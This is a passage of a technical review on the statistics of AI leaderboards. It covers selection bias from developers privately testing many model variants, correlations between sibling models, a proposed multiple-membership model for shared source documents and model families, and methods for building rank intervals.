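| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column allows for error in the lead's standard error and in the correlation with the rival, because selection can affect both estimates. The lead survives 27 hidden variants only if the correlation between them is at least 0.69 by the simpler calculation, or 0.85 by the stricter one. The assumed correlation has to be the minimum over all pairs of variants, because an average could hide a variant that is unlike the others and so gives the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

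### Why the same siblings correlate at 0.90, 0.46 or 0.92

Because much depends on the correlation, Yang and Chen trained families of variants to measure it. They tested one family, five fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model, on the 14,042 items of MMLU and the 1,319 maths problems of GSM8K, and used the plain average of the two accuracies as the ranked score. Three calculations gave very different values for the typical correlation between two siblings.

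| Calculation | Influence of MMLU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All items pooled | 91% of the items | 0.90 |
| Ranked score, new items | 9% of the variance | 0.46 |
| Ranked score, new MMLU subjects | 87% of the variance | 0.92 |

The siblings' results are much more alike on MMLU (a correlation of 0.94) than on GSM8K (0.40). A correlation computed from the pooled items mostly reflects MMLU, which has over ten times as many items. The ranked score weights both benchmarks equally, but accuracy on GSM8K is much noisier because it is measured on so few items. GSM8K accounts for 91% of the random variation in the ranked score, and the siblings' correlation on that score is only 0.46. This is the correlation that matters for selection, because the developer picks the variant with the best ranked score. Using the pooled correlation instead would make the selection look almost harmless.

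In the last calculation, Yang and Chen changed the target population by drawing new sets of subjects rather than new questions from the same 57 MMLU subjects. MMLU scores vary much more between sets of subjects than between sets of questions. The sibling models are strong and weak in the same subjects, so their scores rise and fall together.

A higher correlation between siblings may not make a lead safer, because the correlation with the rival can rise too. For the top entry above, resampling subjects raised the correlation with the rival from 0.57 to 0.76. As a result, the minimum correlation between siblings needed for the lead to survive 27 variants increased from 0.69 to 0.86.

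The type of training also matters. Among the six families that Yang and Chen trained, the typical correlation between ranked scores was 0.42 to 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. It was 0.81 in the one family trained on preferences between pairs of answers, a method that changed the model very little. These are all small open models, and nobody outside the large companies can measure the same correlation for those companies' private variants.

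On Chatbot Arena, sibling models' scores are almost uncorrelated, probably because different users vote on each model. Yang and Chen estimated correlations of −0.05 to −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same provider. That is a small sample, but if it is typical, shared lineage does almost nothing to reduce the bias from picking the best-scoring variant, as Meta could do with the 27 it tested there.

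### An audit of 394 leads

Yang and Chen applied the method to all 394 comparisons between neighbouring entries from different providers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was not significant even without any allowance for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

A list of 395 AI models is bound to have tiny gaps between neighbours, and entries 100 places apart may still differ clearly. For most neighbours on such a list, the limited number of items already leaves too much uncertainty to tell which model is better. Hidden variants are therefore a concern only for the few leads that would otherwise be significant.

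The three exceptions were the leads of the first, second and third entries, at 2.61, 3.26 and 1.81 standard errors. If we assume 27 hidden variants and a minimum correlation of 0.56, the first and third leads are no longer significant. The second entry is so similar to its rival (a correlation of 0.87) that the statistical model doesn't apply at 0.56, but its lead remains significant after the Bonferroni correction, which needs no assumption about correlation. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth entry's lead of 3.01 standard errors remains significant after every correction under the same assumptions.

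Yang and Chen took the figure of 27 from Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that the developers on these leaderboards tested that many variants in private. But 3.2% of the organisations in the Open LLM Leaderboard's public records openly submitted at least 27 models, so the number is not extreme. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants in advance. The calculated limits no longer apply if a developer uses each result to design the next variant, so Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the number of variants and a record of when the developer chose them.

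## One statistical model for both kinds of sharing

Shared documents and shared ancestors affect the same results, so it makes sense to model them together. A single equation can do this with two sets of membership weights, one for the documents in an item and one for the families of an AI model. Nobody appears to have published a multiple-membership model fitted to an AI leaderboard, so the equation below is a proposal, although its parts are well established.

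### The joint equation

Let $p_{im}$ be the probability that AI model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly. The equation describes the log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is 0 for a probability of 50% and 1.1 for 75%:

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = \alpha_m - \Big(b_i + \sum_d w_{id}\,u_d\Big) + \sum_d w_{id}\,g_{md} + \sum_d\sum_f w_{id}\,v_{mf}\,h_{df}.$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Variance |
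|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_m$ | Ability of the AI model | None (fixed effect) |
| $b_i$ | Difficulty of the item beyond that of its documents | $\sigma_b^2$ |
| $u_d$ | Difficulty of the document for all AI models | $\sigma_u^2$ |
| $g_{md}$ | Special strength of one AI model on the document | $\sigma_g^2$ |
| $h_{df}$ | Special strength of a whole family on the document | $\sigma_h^2$ |

The sum in brackets is the item's total difficulty. Because this sum is subtracted, $b_i$ and $u_d$ are now positive for hard items and documents, whereas in the earlier linear equations they were positive for easy ones.

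Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1.0 and belongs to a single family, and an item draws equally on two documents. The item's own difficulty is 0.2 and the documents' difficulties are 0.6 and −0.2, which average 0.2, so the total difficulty is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. The AI model's own strengths on the two documents are 0.3 and −0.1, which average 0.1. Its family's strengths are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. The log-odds of a correct answer are $1.0 - 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.0$, which is a probability of 73%. Without the family's strength on these documents, the probability would be 67%.

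The equation has no separate noise term because randomness enters when the probability becomes a right or wrong answer. An AI model with a 73% chance of answering correctly still fails 27% of the time.

Browne and colleagues provide a general framework that includes a version for right-or-wrong outcomes and adds a term for each further classification. The interactions fit into it if we treat every combination as a group, so that "document 3 with DeepSeek-R1" is one group and "document 3 with the Qwen family" is another. Every sum in the equation is then an ordinary multiple-membership term. The sums average the effects of an item's documents, which may poorly describe questions that need every document.

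### Existing models with part of this structure

Educational testing has the same two problems. Pupils answer a group of questions about one text (the group is called a testlet), and pupils in the same class have the same teacher. Basic test theory assumes that two results are unrelated once the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties are known. This assumption fails when questions share a text or pupils share a class. Jiao, Kamata, Wang and Jin called the combination "dual local dependence" in a 2012 paper.

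Kuang, in *xiaoxue's review*, summarizes a proposed four-level model with effects for items, testlets, persons and groups of persons. Everyone answers the same testlets. Jin, in *Kuan-Yu's comment*, adds that the model was compared with three simpler ones: one with neither kind of grouping, one with only grouped persons and one with only testlets. *A Multilevel Testlet Joint Model of Responses and Response Time* extends the approach to how long people take to answer.

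With documents as testlets and families as classes, this is close to the joint equation. But testlet models usually allow an item to belong to only one testlet. Also, a class effect on ability makes all members of a class better or worse on every item, so it can't represent a family's special strength on one document.

The best-known hierarchical framework in AI evaluation is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper describes statistical models that group benchmarks into domains such as coding or reasoning, and software for fitting them. It mentions model families as a possible source of variation, but its examples have no family effects.

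One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. It uses only the number of right answers on each benchmark and has no effect for individual items, so the difficulty of shared items doesn't cancel and the comparison is less precise than a paired one. Another example, on the agent benchmark GAIA, does include an effect for each task.

Luettgau and colleagues also show how a hierarchical model can change what a score measures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The plain average is about 78% because most of the items test reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domain scores. The two figures apply to populations with different mixes of items, so neither corrects the other, although Luettgau and colleagues regard the plain average as an overestimate.

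The same caution applies to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. It reports that ignoring the hierarchy biases estimates of performance. Its finding about small datasets is more useful here. On an agent benchmark, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters.

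The closest precedent for AI models is *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in the Roblox game engine. Thirteen AI models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM families attempted 84 tasks 16 times each. In the statistical model, each AI model's ability is the sum of a family part and an individual part. About 79% of the variance in ability was between families, and the share was still 76% without the family term. Shuffling the family labels reduced it to 25%, the share expected by chance with 13 models in four groups.

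The 84 tasks in *OpenGameEval* also share material, because they are built on 11 game worlds. *OpenGameEval* checks the effect of this separately by resampling whole worlds. The correlation between tasks in the same world was about zero, and the standard errors grew by only 6% on average. This may be partly because one of the "worlds" is a bare baseplate, so the tasks set there have little content in common. *OpenGameEval* therefore accounts for both kinds of sharing, but not in a single equation. Each task also belongs to only one world, and each AI model to only one family.

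*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives each family a random effect, and adds each AI model's size and training data as predictors. It models whole-benchmark scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so it has no terms for documents.

### What the results can identify

Each variance in the joint equation leaves a trace in how strongly pairs of results are correlated. To keep the algebra short, let every item have one document and every AI model one family. The equation then gives these covariances between the log-odds of two results:

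| Two results | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Unrelated AI models, two items from one document | $\sigma_u^2$ |
| Siblings, two items from one document | $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_h^2$ |
| One AI model, two items from one document | $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_h^2 + \sigma_g^2$ |
| Unrelated AI models, one item | $\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_b^2$ |

Subtracting one row from another isolates each variance. For example, if siblings resemble each other on a document more than unrelated AI models do, the difference is $\sigma_h^2$. Estimating it therefore requires at least one family with several members and documents with several items. When memberships overlap, the covariance for two AI models $m$ and $m'$ on two items $i$ and $j$ is

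$$\Big(\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_h^2\sum_f v_{mf}\,v_{m'f}\Big)\sum_d w_{id}\,w_{jd}.$$

The family part depends on both overlaps, so it is zero unless the AI models share an ancestor and the items share a document.

Siblings may also agree on an item for reasons unrelated to its documents, such as similar habits in reading multiple-choice options. An effect for each combination of family and item can represent this. The data can identify the variance of this effect if siblings agree more on the same item than the other terms predict.

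With a single attempt at each item, the analyst can't distinguish a lasting weakness on that item from bad luck. Anand makes the same point about AI judges and collected three runs of every judgment for this reason. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation because it analyses one score for each combination of AI model, benchmark and language, so its noise term includes any three-way interaction. Being unable to separate lasting weaknesses from luck is mostly harmless for a leaderboard, because the standard error for new items depends only on their combined variance.

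On GAIA, Luettgau and colleagues found that AI models usually passed or failed all ten attempts at a task. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated runs often vary more than the usual binomial formula predicts, and they add a parameter for the extra variation. Without such a term, or an effect for each combination of AI model and item, a statistical model treats ten attempts at one task almost like attempts at ten different tasks. *OpenGameEval*'s model of ability has no such term, so its intervals for ability are probably too narrow.

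The 95% interval for the 79% in *OpenGameEval* is 71% to 87%, but it describes only those four families. If they are treated as a sample from a wider population, the standard formula for grouped data gives very roughly 30% to 98%. More tasks would not narrow this interval much, because four families provide only three independent differences. The theory behind Cai and colleagues' method therefore requires many families, not just many AI models per family. Cai and colleagues describe their families as a working grouping rather than a random sample.

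The interaction variance $\sigma_h^2$ is easier to estimate than the variance of ability between families. With 20 documents and four families, there are $19 \times 3 = 57$ independent contrasts for estimating $\sigma_h^2$, compared with three for the variance between families. But the equation assumes that $\sigma_h^2$ is the same in every family, and four families are too few to check this.

Comparing listed AI models doesn't require an estimate of the variance of ability. In Anand's study of 42 systems, the interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate, but the smallest detectable difference was known to within about 7%.

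### A worked example

Percentages are easier to follow than log-odds, so this example uses the linear version of the equation. A benchmark has 100 items and 20 documents. Every item draws equally on two documents, and every document appears in ten items. For each AI model, the noise variance is 0.15 and the variance of its interactions with documents is 0.02.

Each document has a share of $10 \times 0.5/100 = 0.05$ in the score. The squares of the 20 shares add up to $20 \times 0.05^2 = 0.05$. For two unrelated AI models, the variance of the difference is

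$$2 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 + \frac{2 \times 0.15}{100} = 0.002 + 0.003 = 0.005,$$

and the standard error is 7.1 points.

An analyst might include the interaction but treat it as independent across items. Averaging over two documents halves the interaction's variance to 0.01 per item, so the variance of the difference becomes $2 \times (0.15 + 0.01)/100 = 0.0032$. The standard error is then 5.7 points, which is too small.

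Now suppose that 80% of the interaction variance is common to siblings, so $\sigma_h^2 = 0.016$ and $\sigma_g^2 = 0.004$. For two AI models A and B with any family weights, the variance is

$$\Big[2\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_h^2\sum_f (v_{Af} - v_{Bf})^2\Big]\sum_d c_d^2 + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n}.$$

The sum over families is 2 for two AI models from separate families and 0 for two from the same family. If A has half its weight on B's family and half on another, the sum is 0.5.

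| Comparison | Standard error | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated AI models | 7.1 points | 13.9 points |
| A belongs half to B's family | 6.2 points | 12.1 points |
| Siblings | 5.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Unrelated, interaction wrongly treated as independent | 5.7 points | 11.1 points |

A 12-point lead is therefore significant between siblings but not between unrelated AI models. An analyst who ignored the shared documents would call it significant in both cases. If siblings also share strengths on individual items, part of the noise cancels too, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is below 5.8 points.

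The 6.2 points may be slightly too low unless A also gets a larger individual variance, because averaging two ancestors halves its family variance.

### Planning a benchmark

Once an analyst has estimated the variances, the same formula predicts how precise a different benchmark would be. In educational measurement, a generalizability study estimates the variances, and a decision study uses them to compare possible designs. For the benchmark above, a decision study gives these standard errors of a difference:

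| Items | Documents | Unrelated AI models | Siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 7.1 points | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 40 | 6.3 points | 5.7 points |
| 200 | 20 | 5.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |

A developer comparing versions of its own AI model gains almost nothing from new documents until the benchmark is large. A public leaderboard benefits from them at a much smaller size, because with only twenty documents the standard error for comparing unrelated AI models stays above 4.5 points.

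Several studies from 2026 estimate variances of this kind. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that, on MMLU, differences between items contributed about 80% of the variance of an average score, the interaction between items and AI models 10.5%, and prompt wording, including its interactions, 2.7%. The study's planning method therefore adds items first, and new prompt wordings only once no more items are available. This advice applies to a score averaged over several AI models. In a comparison of two models, the variance from differences between items would largely cancel, and the interaction between items and models would matter most.

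Uppadhyay and colleagues found a much larger interaction between seven open AI models and a set of multilingual benchmarks. It accounted for 46.3% of the variance in scores on reasoning benchmarks, more than the overall differences between the models did, but on language understanding benchmarks the overall differences accounted for 66.7%. Both percentages are uncertain because the seven models come from only four providers and the reasoning group has six benchmarks. Still, they are a reason to estimate the interaction separately for each kind of task.

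Anand's formula for judged benchmarks adds the judge as another source of variation. AI judges also have ancestors, and the judges in Anand's study disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them. An analyst could therefore also give family weights to the judges on a leaderboard that uses AI judges. However, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges Anand's design required.

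### Fitting the model

A joint fit needs results for every item, a list of each item's source documents, and a record of each AI model's ancestry. Results are the easiest to find. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines MMLU records for 6,544 entries from two leaderboards, and *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses answers from 3,966 AI models, scored as right or wrong. But MMLU is organised by subject, not by source document. HotpotQA and FRAMES link their questions to Wikipedia articles, so they would be better choices if someone collected results for enough AI models.

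The analyst starts with a table that has one row for each combination of item and AI model, and adds columns for the groups and their weights. Suppose that item 7 draws on documents 3 and 9, and that the AI model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with half its weight on each ancestor. Its row contains these memberships:

| Term | Groups | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Document difficulty | Document 3; document 9 | 0.5 |
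| Document with AI model | Each document with this AI model | 0.5 |
| Document with family | Each document with Qwen and with DeepSeek | 0.25 |

Every group needs its own label, so that "document 3" in one benchmark is not confused with "document 3" in another.

The model also needs priors, which are distributions that describe which values are plausible before seeing the results. They matter most for the standard deviations of the random effects. For several of these standard deviations, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. This puts 95% of the probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points for an AI model that solves half the items. The interactions in the worked example have a standard deviation of 14 points, or about 0.6 on the log-odds scale. If the benchmark is small, a prior this narrow could make real interactions look negligible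 and the intervals too narrow. A scale of 1 would put 95% of the probability below about 2.

Refitting with a different prior is a useful way to see what changes. *OpenGameEval* did this for the spread of task difficulty, and the estimated standard deviation rose from 1.5 to 8.0. The order of the tasks hardly changed, and the share of ability between families remained at 79%. The spread was so uncertain because, for more than half of the pairs of AI model and task, either every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Such results show that a task is very easy or very hard for a model, but not how easy or how hard. The paper's statistical model also estimates how sharply each task separates strong from weak AI models, and this can compensate for a change in the spread of difficulty. The joint equation leaves out that parameter, which could not be estimated well from a short list of AI models.

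The statistical model is usually fitted by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces thousands of draws. Each draw is a complete set of values for the unknowns, and sets that fit the results and priors better appear more often. With 50 AI models from five families and the benchmark above, there are 1,270 effects and four variances to estimate. Browne and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets in which some pupils had attended two schools. Its estimates had very little bias, and its intervals were much more reliable than those from an older iterative method.

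Random effects can slow the algorithm because the plausible range of each effect depends on a standard deviation that is also unknown. A common remedy is to write each effect as the standard deviation times a standard normal variable and have the algorithm draw the two separately. Luettgau and colleagues recommend running four independent chains, each with 2,000 draws for tuning and another 2,000 to 4,000 to keep.

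Leckie notes that few packages have specific routines for multiple-membership models and names MLwiN as an exception. MLwiN requires a licence, but users can run it from R or Stata. The tutorial *Running a Multiple Membership Model* shows the R commands for fitting a model to data on 5,200 pupils with up to 12 teachers each. The data have 12 columns for the teachers and 12 for the weights, and the user passes both sets to the program. Fitting the model took less than four seconds.

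The thread *Binary outcome Multiple membership model*, on the support forum of the University of Bristol's Centre for Multilevel Modelling, gives a matching example for right-or-wrong outcomes. The user sets the outcome distribution to binomial and wraps the outcome in `logit()`. A reply explains that the list of memberships needs an entry for every level, with `NA` for levels that have no multiple membership.

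A general Bayesian library such as NumPyro, which HiBayES and *OpenGameEval* both use, is more flexible. The analyst stores the document weights in a matrix with one row per item and one column per document. Multiplying this matrix by the list of document effects gives all the weighted sums at once. The interactions work the same way.

Several checks should come before any ranking:

- The chains should agree. A statistic called R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and it should be close to 1.
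- The number of effective draws should be large. Successive draws resemble each other, so in the tutorial 5,000 draws of the average score were worth only 341 independent ones. The tutorial also ran a single chain, which rules out a comparison between chains.
- The terms should improve the fit. In the tutorial, including the teachers lowered the deviance information criterion from 56,782 to 56,568, and a difference of more than ten is usually enough to prefer the lower value.
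- Data simulated from the fitted model should have about the same correlations as the real results, for siblings and for unrelated AI models.
- The standard errors of differences should be similar to those from the pairwise estimator, which needs no weights. A large gap suggests wrong weights or an unsuitable rule for combining documents.

After these checks, the analyst sorts the abilities within each draw to get a complete ranking, which preserves the correlations between AI models. Luettgau and colleagues instead compare two AI models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap, and they call the two equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. This can wrongly label two models equivalent when one has little data, because its very wide interval may contain the other's narrow one. Subtracting one ability from the other within each draw avoids this problem.

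The same draws can describe different target populations. The abilities $\alpha_m$ alone describe performance on new documents of the same kind. For a claim about only the documents in the benchmark, the analyst adds each AI model's average interaction with those documents before sorting:

$$\alpha_m + \sum_d c_d\Big(g_{md} + \sum_f v_{mf}\,h_{df}\Big).$$

### Should siblings influence each other's rank?

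Many hierarchical models treat ability itself as a random effect around a family average. The estimate for an AI model is then a compromise between its own score and the average of its siblings, an effect known as shrinkage. In the linear version, with a known family average,

$$\text{estimate} = \lambda \times \text{own score} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{family average}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2},$$

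where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of ability within families and $SE$ is the standard error of the score.

Shrinkage can change the order of a leaderboard. Suppose $\tau$ is 4 points and the standard error is 2 points, so $\lambda$ is 0.8.

| AI model | Own score | Family average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 68.0% |
| B | 69% | 75% | 70.2% |

A answered more items correctly, but B now ranks higher because it has stronger siblings.

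If AI models in the same family perform alike, these estimates have smaller errors on average than the plain scores. They are therefore useful for predicting how an AI model will do on other tasks, especially when only a few results are available. They are harder to defend as a ranking. Readers expect each entry's rank to depend on its own answers, and shrinkage would underestimate an unusually good AI model from a weak family. A developer could also raise one entry's estimate by submitting other strong models from the same family.

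The joint equation avoids this by making ability a fixed effect. In a Bayesian fit, each $\alpha_m$ gets its own wide prior, with no family average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also treats AI models as fixed, on the grounds that analysts choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of models. Similarity within a family then enters the equation only through the interactions, which average zero over the population of documents. The interactions affect the uncertainty of a lead without pulling the ability estimates of models in the same family towards each other.

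With fixed abilities, the linear version ranks AI models in the same order as the plain scores if every AI model answers every item and all documents have equal shares. Otherwise the order can change. If one document supplies half of the items, the fit gives each of those items less weight because they partly repeat each other. This can make two AI models with close scores swap places, as giving every project equal weight did on SWE-bench Verified. If an AI model has no results for some documents, the fit uses its siblings' results to estimate how it would have done on them, which brings back a little of the siblings' influence.

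Random abilities remain the better choice for questions about families or about an AI model that has not yet been tested. If a family contains both small and large models, however, shrinking estimates toward the plain family average is too crude. Adding size and training data as predictors, as in the framework of Cai and colleagues, moves a small model's estimate toward the performance expected of its family at that size.

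## From uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

Standard errors measure the uncertainty in scores and score differences, but most leaderboard readers look first at the positions. A rank interval is a range of positions compatible with the data at a stated level, such as 95%. On a crowded leaderboard, it can span a dozen places even if every score is accurate to within a few points.

### Why a rank is harder to estimate than a score

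Let $\theta_m$ be the average of AI model $m$ over the target population. Its true rank is one more than the number of AI models that are better:

$$r_m = 1 + \#\{k : \theta_k > \theta_m\}.$$

An AI model's score depends only on its own results, but its rank also depends on the results of every other model. In a table of 173 entries, each rank is therefore the outcome of 172 comparisons.

A rank also stays the same until two scores cross, then changes by a whole place, so a tiny error can decide the order of close competitors. Xu and colleagues simulated two AI models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% and independent results on 500 items. The worse model finished first on 43.4% of the simulated benchmarks. If their true success rates were equal, adding items would shrink the gap between their observed scores, but each would still finish ahead half the time.

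Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) explain in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that reading ranks off the confidence intervals of individual scores is generally invalid, because the order depends on the differences between scores. A valid rank interval therefore starts from intervals or tests for those differences.

Ties make even the true rank ambiguous. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) assigns each tied AI model a set of ranks. If three models are equally good and only one other is better, each of the three has the ranks 2, 3 and 4. An interval for any of them counts as correct only if it contains all three ranks.

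### The present benchmark and the next test

A reader may want to know an AI model's true rank on the kind of items in the benchmark, or its likely rank on a different test. Neuhof and Benjamini use a confidence interval for the first and a prediction interval for the second. (They call each test a "task", meaning a whole dataset or subject and not a single item.)

A prediction interval for a model's rank on a new test is built from its rank intervals on the existing tests. The lower ends and the upper ends are sorted separately, and the extremes are trimmed. With 47 MMLU subjects and a nominal level of 50%, the prediction interval runs from the 12th-smallest lower end to the 36th-smallest upper end. If new subjects come from the same population as the old ones, this interval contains the model's true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time. The guarantee is five points below the nominal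 level because the intervals for individual subjects can be wrong. At a level near 95%, the prediction interval would run from nearly the smallest lower end to nearly the largest upper end, and could be too wide to be useful.

More items narrow the confidence interval but may not improve the prediction much, because an AI model's true rank can differ between subjects.

Overall ratings and prediction intervals can also rank methods differently. The TabArena benchmark compares 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets. Its overall ratings placed one version of a simple nearest-neighbour method above five other entries, but the prediction intervals placed all versions of that method consistently at the bottom, so they are likely to perform poorly on a new dataset.

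The constructions below are all for the first kind of interval.

### Counting significant wins and losses

The most dependable construction counts the rivals that are clearly better and the rivals that are clearly worse. For a 95% interval, Neuhof and Benjamini proceed as follows:

1. Compare the AI model with every rival on the same items. Each comparison gives one p-value for "the rival is better" and another for "the rival is worse".
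2. Sort the p-values for "better". With $K$ rivals, Holm's correction compares the smallest with $2.5\%/K$, the next with $2.5\%/(K-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.
3. Add one to the number of rivals that passed. This is the best position compatible with the data.
4. Do the same for "worse", and subtract the number that passed from the total number of AI models. This is the worst position.

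In the invented example below, the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 1.5 points.

| AI model | Score | Interval for each AI model separately | Intervals for all AI models jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 1–2 |
| B | 77% | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| C | 75% | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| D | 73% | 3–4 | 2–4 |
| E | 68% | 5 | 5 |

A leads C by 5 points, or 3.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.04%, below the first threshold of 0.625%. B leads C by only 2 points, with a p-value of 9%, so the procedure stops. Only A is clearly better than C, so C can be second at best. By the same steps, only E is clearly worse, so C can be fourth at worst.

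The separate intervals for A and B conflict, because A's contains only first place and B's also includes first place. A and B are each tested against four rivals, and Holm's threshold for the comparison between them depends on the other three comparisons, which differ for A and B. Each interval has a 95% guarantee by itself, which is enough for someone who decided in advance to ask about B. Someone who looks at the table first and then asks about the winner needs the joint intervals, which treat all 20 one-sided tests as a single family and are all correct at once at least 95% of the time.

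Shared documents affect the intervals only through the standard error of the difference. If accounting for them raises that standard error from 1.5 to 1.9 points, the separate intervals become as wide as the joint ones in the last column.

The test gets stricter as the number of rivals grows. With 173 entries, the first threshold is 0.015%, or about 3.6 standard errors. The difference between the leaders of SWE-bench Verified in July 2026 had a standard error of 1.2 points, so two entries that similar would need a gap of more than four points. The required gap falls to about 3.7 points after 150 weaker entries have passed the test. A single test planned in advance would require about 2.4 points.

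Holm's correction works however the tests are correlated, but this makes it conservative. The R package *csranks* (2024) instead uses resampling to find a threshold that fits the actual correlations, which usually gives shorter intervals. It can also find the set of AI models that could be among the true top three or ten. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the package's normal approximation is unsuitable for small samples.

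They also applied the Holm method to votes from Chatbot Arena on 45 AI models from 2025. The top model's interval contained only first place, while the second-placed model's ran from second to seventh. About half of the intervals matched the platform's "rank spread", and most of the others were wider.

### Resampling the items and ranking again

A simpler method is to draw items from the benchmark with replacement, as many as it contains, and recalculate every AI model's score on the drawn items. The analyst ranks the new scores, repeats this thousands of times, and keeps the middle 95% of each AI model's positions. This preserves the correlations between AI models' scores, which matters when comparing one AI model with a group of related ones.

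The resampling method fails when AI models are tied or nearly tied. The resampled scores vary around the observed scores, which already contain noise. Suppose 30 AI models are equally good and one finishes last by bad luck. Its resampled scores vary around that unluckily low score, so the model rarely ranks near the top, and its interval leaves out positions that it shares with all the others. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) cites a proof that the method doesn't reach its stated coverage with ties, except when there are only two competitors.

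Neuhof and Benjamini measured the failure in simulations with 10 or 30 AI models and 10 or 200 observations of each. To create ties, they replaced the true scores of some AI models with a common average. The next table gives the intervals' average coverage over all settings, for intended levels of 90% to 98%.

| Method | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled ranks | 66% | 98% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 98% | more than 99% |

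The 66% is partly a result of the strict definition of a correct interval. An interval that misses one of ten tied positions counts as a complete failure, although many readers would find it only slightly too short. Exact ties are also rare in practice. In one setting with 30 AI models and an intended level of 95%, the resampled intervals had 58% coverage and the pairwise ones 99%, even though the resampled intervals were about three quarters as wide (24% of the list against 31%).

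Near ties are common, however. Yang and Chen audited 394 leads between neighbouring ranks, and only three were significant. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against resampled rank intervals because institutions also tend to differ only slightly. The pairwise method is the safer default, though its intervals are somewhat wider than necessary.

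### Ranking each posterior draw

A Bayesian fit gives thousands of draws of the AI models' abilities. Sorting the abilities within each draw produces a ranking, and the middle 95% of an AI model's positions across these rankings is its 95% interval for rank.

The same draws give an expected rank, which is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* calculated it for 13 fertility clinics with pregnancy rates between 14.8% and 32.4%. The expected ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of from 1 to 13. The tenth clinic, which had treated only 180 cycles, had an expected rank of 9.4. An expected rank is easy to put in a table, but it doesn't show the width of the interval. A value of 7 out of 13 could belong to a clinic that is certainly average or to one about which little is known.

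Posterior draws account for shared documents, so there is no need to decide how to resample an item with two sources. But ties are still a problem. If each ability has its own wide prior, as in the joint equation, the draws scatter around the observed scores much as resamples do, so the intervals are too short for the same reason. Shrinkage from random abilities would help, but it would also let an AI model's siblings influence its rank.

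A reasonable compromise is to use the draws only for the differences. The analyst subtracts one ability from another in every draw, takes the standard deviation of these differences as the standard error, and applies Holm's correction. Counting the draws in which the rival is ahead would be too coarse for a long leaderboard, because with 8,000 draws, a threshold of 0.015% corresponds to about one draw.

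### One set of answers, three different rankings

The choice of target population can matter more than the choice of method. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show this with 15 AI models that answered MMLU questions under 100 prompt wordings. They used 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and built rank intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction, varying only the unit of analysis.

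| Unit | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 570,000 | AI models clearly separated |
| Each prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Almost the same |
| Each subject, averaged over its questions and prompts | 57 | Several overlap, and three AI models could be fourth |

The three rows have the same scores and differ only in their standard errors. The first row treats 100 versions of a question as 100 independent questions, which matches no realistic population. The second row suits a claim about new wordings of the same questions. The third suits a claim about new subjects, and it amounts to clustering by subject when all subjects have the same number of questions. Using only 57 of the prompt wordings left the second row's standard errors about the same, so having fewer units alone doesn't explain the third row's larger standard errors. For a claim about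 new questions in the same 57 subjects, the unit would be the question, averaged over its wordings, which gives 5,700 units.

The separation in the first two rows also depends on counting every difference, however small. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the analysis with an indifference margin, which tests whether one AI model is better than another by more than a chosen amount. With a margin of two percentage points, intervals overlapped for all three units. Such a margin is useful to a buyer who would not switch models for a smaller gain.

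They also propose dropping subjects on which the AI models hardly differ, such as virology. This removed 27 of the 57 subjects. The remaining comparisons are easier to interpret, but the ranking then covers only subjects on which these 15 AI models clearly differ. A user with questions about virology would learn less from it than from the original ranking, which also counted subjects where the choice of AI model makes little difference.

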